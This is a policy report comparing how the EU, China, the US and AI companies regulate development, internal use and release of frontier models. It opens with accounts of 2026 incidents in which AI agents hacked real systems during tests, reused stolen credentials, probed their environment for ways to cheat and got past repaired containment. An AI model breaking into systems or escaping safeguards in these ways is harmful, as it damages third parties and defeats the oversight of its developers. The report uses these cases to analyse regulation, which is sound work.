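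Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public website for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

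Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. That is reasonable for the open internet connection, which was a human mistake, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had identified as real. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model decided to stop, but accepts that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

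### The Medicare portal

The third case, which did not involve a hacking test, began in June when OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. There it retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) identifies the agent as a research model. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

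The known harm was small. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

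The delay in alerting the Australian government was worse than the damage from the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. About four weeks later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody there opened the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it in a speech to the United Nations later that month.

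| Victim | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim | Developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 21 July |
| Three companies | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not reached) | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |

Hugging Face, a technology company with a capable security team, was the only victim known to have noticed a break-in before the developer got in touch. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Services Australia learned of its break-in from an OpenAI email 83 days after it happened.

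### Three gaps in rules on internal use

In January 2026, before any of these incidents, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how American and European rules cover internal deployment. They use that term for systems that already do useful work inside the company, not for those still under development. Most of the 2026 incidents happened earlier, during tests, so even a law that fully covered internal deployment might have missed them.

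The first gap is unclear scope. Laws often exempt research, but a system that helps to build its successor is both a research project and a tool in use. The Medicare agent, for example, was looking up medical spending, which is ordinary office work. If an employee had needed the figures, the run would have been internal use. But OpenAI found the breach in a review of training and test runs, which a law might well exempt as research. The effect on the portal would have been the same under either label. If legal duties depend on the label, a company that classifies its own runs also decides which duties apply to it.

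One-time compliance checks leave another gap because a model inside a company keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January and then receives new training and new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Something similar happened before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and shared information without permission. An inspector who approved an early version could have been wrong about the July version. The agents also got past the repaired safeguards and back onto the internet within days.

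The developer holds nearly all the information. Anthropic's records contained evidence of a break-in from April, but nobody read it until late July. Even a regulator with the power to demand those records would have needed a reason to ask for them. Kwon and Casper describe this as circular, because regulators need information to establish their authority but need authority to get that information.

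A duty to report accidents would not have been enough here, because Anthropic could not report what it had not noticed. Developers also need a duty to monitor dangerous tests as they happen, or at least to read the records soon afterwards.

The companies eventually published a great deal, but each decided when to look and what to publish. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies that caused them. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how outsiders pressed OpenAI for details in the days after its first announcement. In August OpenAI published a full technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Anthropic criticised its own precautions and encouraged other developers to search their records.

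### What the companies' own policies require

Leading developers have written policies that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separates release from development most clearly. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches "high" capability in an area such as hacking or biology needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has decided which safeguards would be sufficient. In hacking, the critical level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

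OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the critical level in June. Within weeks, Sol and the research model had found and combined previously unknown flaws in real companies' systems. Some safety experts concluded that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI said it would consider the incident under the framework after finishing its investigation. In its August account, the company wrote that its forthcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but did not say whether the research model had them.

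The incident shows a problem with any policy of this kind. A company learns whether a model is critical by testing it, often with its safeguards turned off to see what it can do. If strict precautions begin only after a model has shown critical ability, the company runs the most dangerous test without them. It would be safer to assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as the best previous one, and to relax the precautions if tests show otherwise.

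OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This threshold is lower than the critical level. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties precautions to levels of capability. It applies mainly to external release, before which the company reviews a written case that the risks are acceptable. In September 2025 the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. That addresses an important danger, but a research model whose main risk is hacking could still fall outside the extension.

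Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tighter security for a model that crossed a capability threshold, even if Anthropic never released it. The company also promised to pause training if it could not provide that security. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause and relies more on regular public reports about risk. Anthropic was free to withdraw its own promise, which is a good reason for governments not to treat such policies as a substitute for law.

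### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and published an agreement that covers models before release. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but it also appeared as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Reports from December list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

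Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises the agreement's four points as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Under the first two, the companies promise to track their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside auditors are to assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review the company's progress.

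None of this depends on a model being released, so the commitment fits the summer's incidents better than the June executive order, which mainly concerned government access to models before launch. An auditor who asked OpenAI for a list of unmonitored tests could have found the weakness behind the Hugging Face incident.

But the commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead, because he thinks competition drives developers to take risks whose harms fall on the public.

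In October the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The September agreement had no dates, so the task force and the companies set some on 3 December, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to hold its board committee's first meeting.

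These deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has acted, but they help much less in judging whether it has done enough, because no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. The companies and the government have also not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). If a company left training runs, or tests by an outside partner such as Irregular, off its own list of key areas, it could meet every deadline and still have the same accident again.

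The unpublished August framework's limits on staff access, which Nolan reported, would do little to prevent accidents like those of 2026. They apply only while the government reviews a model before its launch, and OpenAI never planned to launch the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

### The cost to ordinary research

Rules that apply before release could interfere with much harmless work. Large developers run a great many experiments, and Anthropic found break-ins in only about one in 23,500 of the test runs it reviewed. An official who had to approve each run would spend nearly all their time on safe ones. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn boundary could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, and that developers have real trade secrets to protect.

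The objection is stronger because tests for dangerous abilities are themselves a safety measure. If a rule makes them slow or expensive, a company may run fewer of them and know less about the models it releases. Isolating a test can also make it less realistic, so the model may behave differently than it would in the world. OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that precautions can disrupt development. It paused some training, moved staff to security work, and still had its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold in late August.

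An alternative is to leave early research unregulated and let victims sue. The break-in at Hugging Face has already led to a class action against OpenAI. The suit alleges that the break-in violated California's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their tests. But no one knows how courts will apply hacking laws to a company whose staff did not intend to hack anyone. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" for similar reasons. Victims also cannot sue until they know what happened, and the companies in Anthropic's tests did not know until Anthropic told them.

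Kwon and Casper suggest protecting most research by basing duties on what a system does instead of what the company calls the work. A duty could begin when the company relies on a system for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. The last condition would have covered all the 2026 incidents. A rule limited to hacking tests would have missed the Medicare agent, which was researching health spending.

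Reduced safeguards alone would be too broad a trigger, because developers add many safeguards late and a large share of ordinary experiments use models without them. A better rule would apply only if the model has also shown serious hacking ability and can run code or use other tools. It should not exempt tests that the developer believes are offline, because both companies wrongly believed theirs were. When these conditions were met, the developer would have to check the isolation independently, monitor the run in real time, name someone with the power to stop it, and quickly tell anyone it harmed. These duties would change how a company conducts a small number of dangerous experiments without limiting how large a model it may train.

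Such a rule would still depend on developers to report honestly which systems met the conditions. Kwon and Casper mention a trigger that regulators could verify more easily, a limit on the total computation spent running a model. This might have worked at OpenAI, where the agents that drove the Hugging Face incident used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning. It would probably not have identified six runs among Anthropic's 141,006. For cases like those, an inspector would need to see the developer's list of tests and check some of the records behind it.

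## How EU and Chinese law divide research, release and use

The European Union and China both have binding rules on general-purpose AI, and both exempt research, but the duties begin at different points. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer takes on duties when it first supplies a model in the EU, and some of those duties cover its earlier work. China's main rules apply once a company offers a service to the public in mainland China.

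### Banned practices and high-risk uses

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI largely as a product. It separates models from the systems that people build with them, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The "provider" of a system is the company that develops it and sells it or starts using it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

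The Act now bans ten practices, listed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text. For example, companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, or read employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Most of the bans cover both selling a system and using it, but the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places covers only use, so a company may still build and sell the technology. Police may use it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, if a judge or independent authority approves. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

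The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two of the ten bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to make such material. The Omnibus's introduction adds that the bans should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

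Here lawmakers restricted release and use and deliberately left development alone. This approach suits this kind of harm fairly well, because a model that can produce such an image harms nobody until someone uses it to make one. It would suit hacking less well, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed.

Other uses are legal but "high-risk". They include using AI in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and check that it is accurate and secure. If the provider trains a model for the system, the training data must meet quality standards. The law therefore defines this category by use but also regulates how companies develop systems for those uses.

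### Duties on general-purpose models

Separate rules cover the models themselves, regardless of how they are used. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Those that release open-weight models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

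The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may need that power for models such as Kimi K2.5, which apparently came close to the frontier with less computation.

*Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

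A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the duties, but have to show that they do in some other way.

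### How far the Act reaches into development

On its face, the Act does not regulate development. It exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development of any model before it reaches the market. The exemptions are meant to respect the freedom of science and support innovation, according to Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act.

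Several duties on the largest models are hard to reconcile with that exemption. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. It may know this before training ends, because it has to reserve computing power. Developers must also document the training process, which they cannot do properly without keeping records during training. Article 55 lists development, alongside sale and use, as a source of the risks that providers must assess. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main pre-training run.

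One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the Act as covering a developer once it releases a model, and then requiring it to account for its earlier work. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has to act during training as though the duties already applied, but it can ignore them if it never supplies the model there.

Internal use is less clear. The Act's definition of "placing on the market" requires a company to supply a model to others. But a company also "puts into service" a system that it supplies for its own use in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer that builds its model into such a system has normally placed the model on the market too. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It does not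 apply to models with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

On this reading, the EU can already regulate a developer that uses a very large model for ordinary work in its Paris office. The argument is weaker if the staff and computers are in San Francisco, because "own use" must be in the EU. It is also weaker if the company describes the work as research. Recitals help courts interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves, so a developer could reasonably contest this reading.

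Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to set points during development at which they will test it again. Their security measures must protect unreleased weights from outside thieves, insiders and models that try to copy themselves elsewhere. By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report that describes, among other things, how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The regulator would therefore learn about months of internal use only afterwards. A developer that never released a model would have no deadline for the report.

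### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses but left those on general-purpose models in place.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new bans on sexual material | 2 December 2026 |
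| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Developers that had a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line.

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the AI Office. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing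 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), and a single whistleblower may be more useful than several inspectors for overseeing internal use.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found the supervisors very cooperative before August and more demanding afterwards.

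The hacking incidents were a harder case for the Commission. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that officials were discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating by mid-October, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. No fine under the Act's rules for models has become public.

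The doubt comes from the exemption for testing before release. That exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by accident, so the definition fits badly. The answer may also differ by model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general release when the break-in began, so OpenAI probably owed the Article 55 duties for it, but perhaps not for the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. It would be odd for the law to cover only the less active model, but the text allows it.

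OpenAI may have had to report the break-in. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Taking a small amount of private data might count as such a breach. The Code is broader, since signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

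### China's rules for public services

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its central rules on general-purpose AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an interface that other companies' software can call.

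The April 2023 draft of the Measures mentioned research and development in its scope. The final version expressly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. The exemption covers research and internal use, with no exception for very powerful models and no compute threshold. It also covers services offered only to people abroad.

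As in Europe, a company that brings a product to market is also responsible for how it was developed. The training data and any model the company builds on must come from lawful sources. The company may not infringe intellectual property, needs consent or another legal basis to use personal data, and must take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Inspectors can ask where the data came from and how workers labelled it.

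Like a publisher, the provider is also responsible for what its service produces. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and may not incite people to overthrow the state or undermine national unity. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter. It must also restrict or cut off customers who use the service to break the law.

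A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and registration. The company first tests its own service, then applies to the CAC's provincial office, which runs further tests and sends the application to the national regulator. Registration is officially a filing, but companies generally wait for it before they launch, so in practice it works much like a licence.

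### How Chinese regulators test outputs

The tests follow a technical document that a national committee issued in February 2024 and that became a recommended national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: political and violent content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

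A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. It then samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Two more sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model declines to answer. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit keeps companies from passing with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject, including harmless questions about Chinese history or politics.

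The standard also covers training data. Staff must check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Applications that only call a registered model go through a lighter process with local officials.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. Companies must put a visible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. China also added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better monitoring of risks, but sets no specific duties for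 developers.

China's clearest rules on development come from research ethics. Since December 2023, organisations have had to submit certain projects to an ethics committee and then to outside experts. They include developing models that can mobilise the public or shape its opinions, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that pose risks to safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed more detailed ethics rules for AI. A non-binding government framework, revised the following month, discusses the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. These measures put some research under supervision before any release, but an ethics committee inside a company is a much weaker check than an outside inspector.

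### One model under both systems

Suppose a developer with offices in Paris and Shanghai trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its staff use the model for six months, and then the developer publishes the weights under an open-source licence. A separate company downloads them and builds a tool that ranks its own job applicants.

| Step | In the EU | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer notifies the Commission and starts its records | The developer follows data and ethics rules |
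| Internal use | The developer's duties are disputed | The developer owes nothing under the Interim Measures |
| Open release | The developer owes all the model duties | The developer must register if it also offers a public service |
| Hiring | The employer follows data protection and discrimination law, then high-risk rules from December 2027 | The employer follows personal information law |

The EU's training-stage duties depend on the developer planning to release the model in Europe. If the developer decides to do so only later, the Commission may not hear about the model until then.

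During the six months of internal use, the developer's main legal risk comes from its Paris office. Its claim to the research exemption is weak if employees there use the model for accounting or customer support. The claim is stronger if they use it only to design the next model, although this may be the more dangerous use. In Shanghai, the Interim Measures exempt both uses.

Publishing the weights clearly counts as a release in Europe, because supplying a model in the course of business places it on the market even if it is free. The open-source exemption does not apply because the model is above the threshold. The developer must therefore assess the model's risks before publishing it. If the AI Office later finds the model dangerous, it can order the developer to withdraw the model, but people who already have copies will keep them.

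The Interim Measures do not mention publishing weights. They regulate services, and a file on a download site is not obviously a service. If the developer also runs a chatbot in China, it will have to register the chatbot. The tests would then cover the chatbot with its filters, which are not released with the weights.

In the last step, the employer is both provider and deployer of the tool under EU law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses for which lawmakers postponed duties. From December 2027 the employer must assess the tool before using it, register it in an EU database, assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI. Until then, applicants rely mainly on anti-discrimination law and on data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions. EU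 law already bans the employer from using the tool to read emotions in video interviews.

A Chinese employer that uses the tool on its own applicants does not offer it to the public, so it does not have to register it. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, the employer must assess the impact of automated decisions beforehand and make them transparent and fair. Applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and can reject one made by software alone. For the next year, then, applicants in the EU and China have fairly similar protection, and little of it comes from laws written for AI.

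### What each system can reach

The EU and China can both control access to their own markets. A foreign developer that supplies a model in the EU owes the same duties as a European one, and China can block foreign services that break its rules. Neither can do much about a developer that stays out of its market, or about someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer. The EU has broader legal powers to look inside a company, because it can ask how the developer trained and tested a model it has released. China has more practical experience and has examined hundreds of services before launch.

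There is little evidence yet on whether the EU's rules have made models safer. The Commission has been able to enforce the model duties for only four months, and the Code's signatories had published safety policies before the Code existed. National enforcement, which will cover most of the rules on high-risk uses, has also been slow to start. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be its contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, as Yicai reports from a European Parliament briefing.

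China's registration figures show that companies could launch a great many services under the rules, but not how many services the process discouraged or how much harm it prevented. The CAC reported in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products. This is good evidence that the regulator acts after launch as well as before, though the figure doesn't measure the results of its enforcement.

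The tests also leave out some dangers. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with hacking, so the developers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not have to show under this standard that their models would refuse it. American and British testers found that both models would help, but they tested the models themselves rather than the registered services inside China, which may refuse more. Still, a system designed mainly to control what the Chinese public reads is unlikely to protect targets abroad, such as a bank in Seoul.

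### The burden on users

European companies complain that the Act can demand more from a business that uses AI than from the company that built the model. In the hiring example, if the model had been trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, its developer would have owed a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The employer, probably with far fewer lawyers, would still have owed a risk management process, technical documentation, human oversight and other measures. The Omnibus's introduction acknowledges that late technical standards had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

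The EU's main principle is that duties should fall on whoever creates the particular risk. A model developer does not know that someone will use its product to rank nurses for a hospital job. The employer chooses that purpose, decides what counts as a good candidate and can compare the results for men and women. For hiring, this is a convincing reason to put most of the duties on the employer.

The argument is less convincing when the fault lies in the model. An employer can notice that a tool ranks women lower, but may be unable to find the cause in training data it has never seen. The Act therefore requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models. Once the high-risk rules apply, a supplier will also have to agree in writing on the information and technical help it will give the provider of a high-risk system. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the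 component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus adds fines for suppliers that fail to comply. This should help customers of a large company with a European office, but an employer that downloaded the weights from a foreign website may have no one to sign an agreement with.

The Omnibus also reduces the employer's own work. Small and medium-sized businesses will be able to file simpler documentation and use quality controls suited to their size, and their maximum fines will be lower. For all employers, the duties will begin 16 months later than planned. The delay helps companies waiting for standards that do not exist yet, but it also leaves job applicants without the intended protections for longer.

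## US laws and bills on models, uses and companies

American legislators have argued about what should bring a company under AI law. The trigger could be a property of the model (such as the computation used to train it), a use (such as hiring or lending), or the size of the company that builds the models.

### California's SB 1047 and Texas's HB 1709

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Some duties, such as securing the weights and building a way to shut the model down, began before training. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it combined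 development rules with deployment rules.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until mid-March 2025, would have regulated AI based on how it was used. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, companies that built, distributed or used AI would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments whenever a system's decisions could materially affect someone's access to things like a job, a loan, insurance or medical care.

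They object that the bill counted almost any small choice as a decision. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. They also expect such paperwork to leave decisions about AI to senior managers, although new general-purpose technologies spread best when many people can experiment with them.

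They argue that rules on use also come too late for some risks. If a model tends to deceive people, it acquired that tendency in training, and its users have little ability to detect it.

These are good objections to HB 1709, but the first is weaker against use rules in general. A legislature could limit the duties to final decisions about whom to hire or insure, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that assessments might be reasonable for a bank or an insurer.

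### How o1-mini would have escaped

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small version of its o1 reasoning model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Much of its skill came from newer training methods and from extra computation while answering. SB 1047 counted only training computation, so Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

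A rough calculation supports them. They cite a paper by Microsoft researchers that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, or weights, though they warn that the figure could be mistaken. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If OpenAI used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, the total would be 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. Later stages of training would add to the total, but they would have to raise it elevenfold for the bill to cover the model. By Epoch AI's estimate, the bill would not have covered Kimi K2.5 either.

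A fixed threshold can also eventually cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies will pass 10^26 operations. Which computation counts is also unclear, because developers restart failed runs and use existing models to write training data for new ones, and each state could treat that computation differently. Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to test for dangerous abilities.

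### Covering companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company's characteristics determine whether the law applies. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The law could then cover all of the company's frontier AI work, including internal use, the protection of secret training methods and the vetting of employees. OpenAI's duties would have extended to o1-mini because OpenAI built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, with possibilities ranging from regular disclosures to inspections like those at nuclear plants.

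They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience treating related companies as one. A more serious objection is that the law would miss small developers. This is partly deliberate, to spare startups the cost of compliance, and the exemption works as long as dangerous capabilities require large budgets. But if training costs fall as fast as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a company that spends $50 million a year could match today's hacking models within two years while staying far below the law's spending threshold.

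The law would put no duties on later users, whether a hospital that runs a downloaded model or a criminal who does the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the problem and say they have no very good answer. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and worry that limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone.

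Company-based rules are therefore a poor defence against capabilities that have already spread, but they are much better suited to accidents inside the leading laboratories. The break-ins during testing in 2026 all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies would easily have met the spending threshold.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, favoured transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

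All three laws combine a model threshold with a company threshold. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, which settles one of the measurement disputes. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, and most of the duties apply to this group.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these, in nearly the same words as California's law, as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions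 and the results of the risk assessments.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

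The laws also cover internal use. California and Illinois require large developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. California's legislators considered making these assessments public. They instead made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

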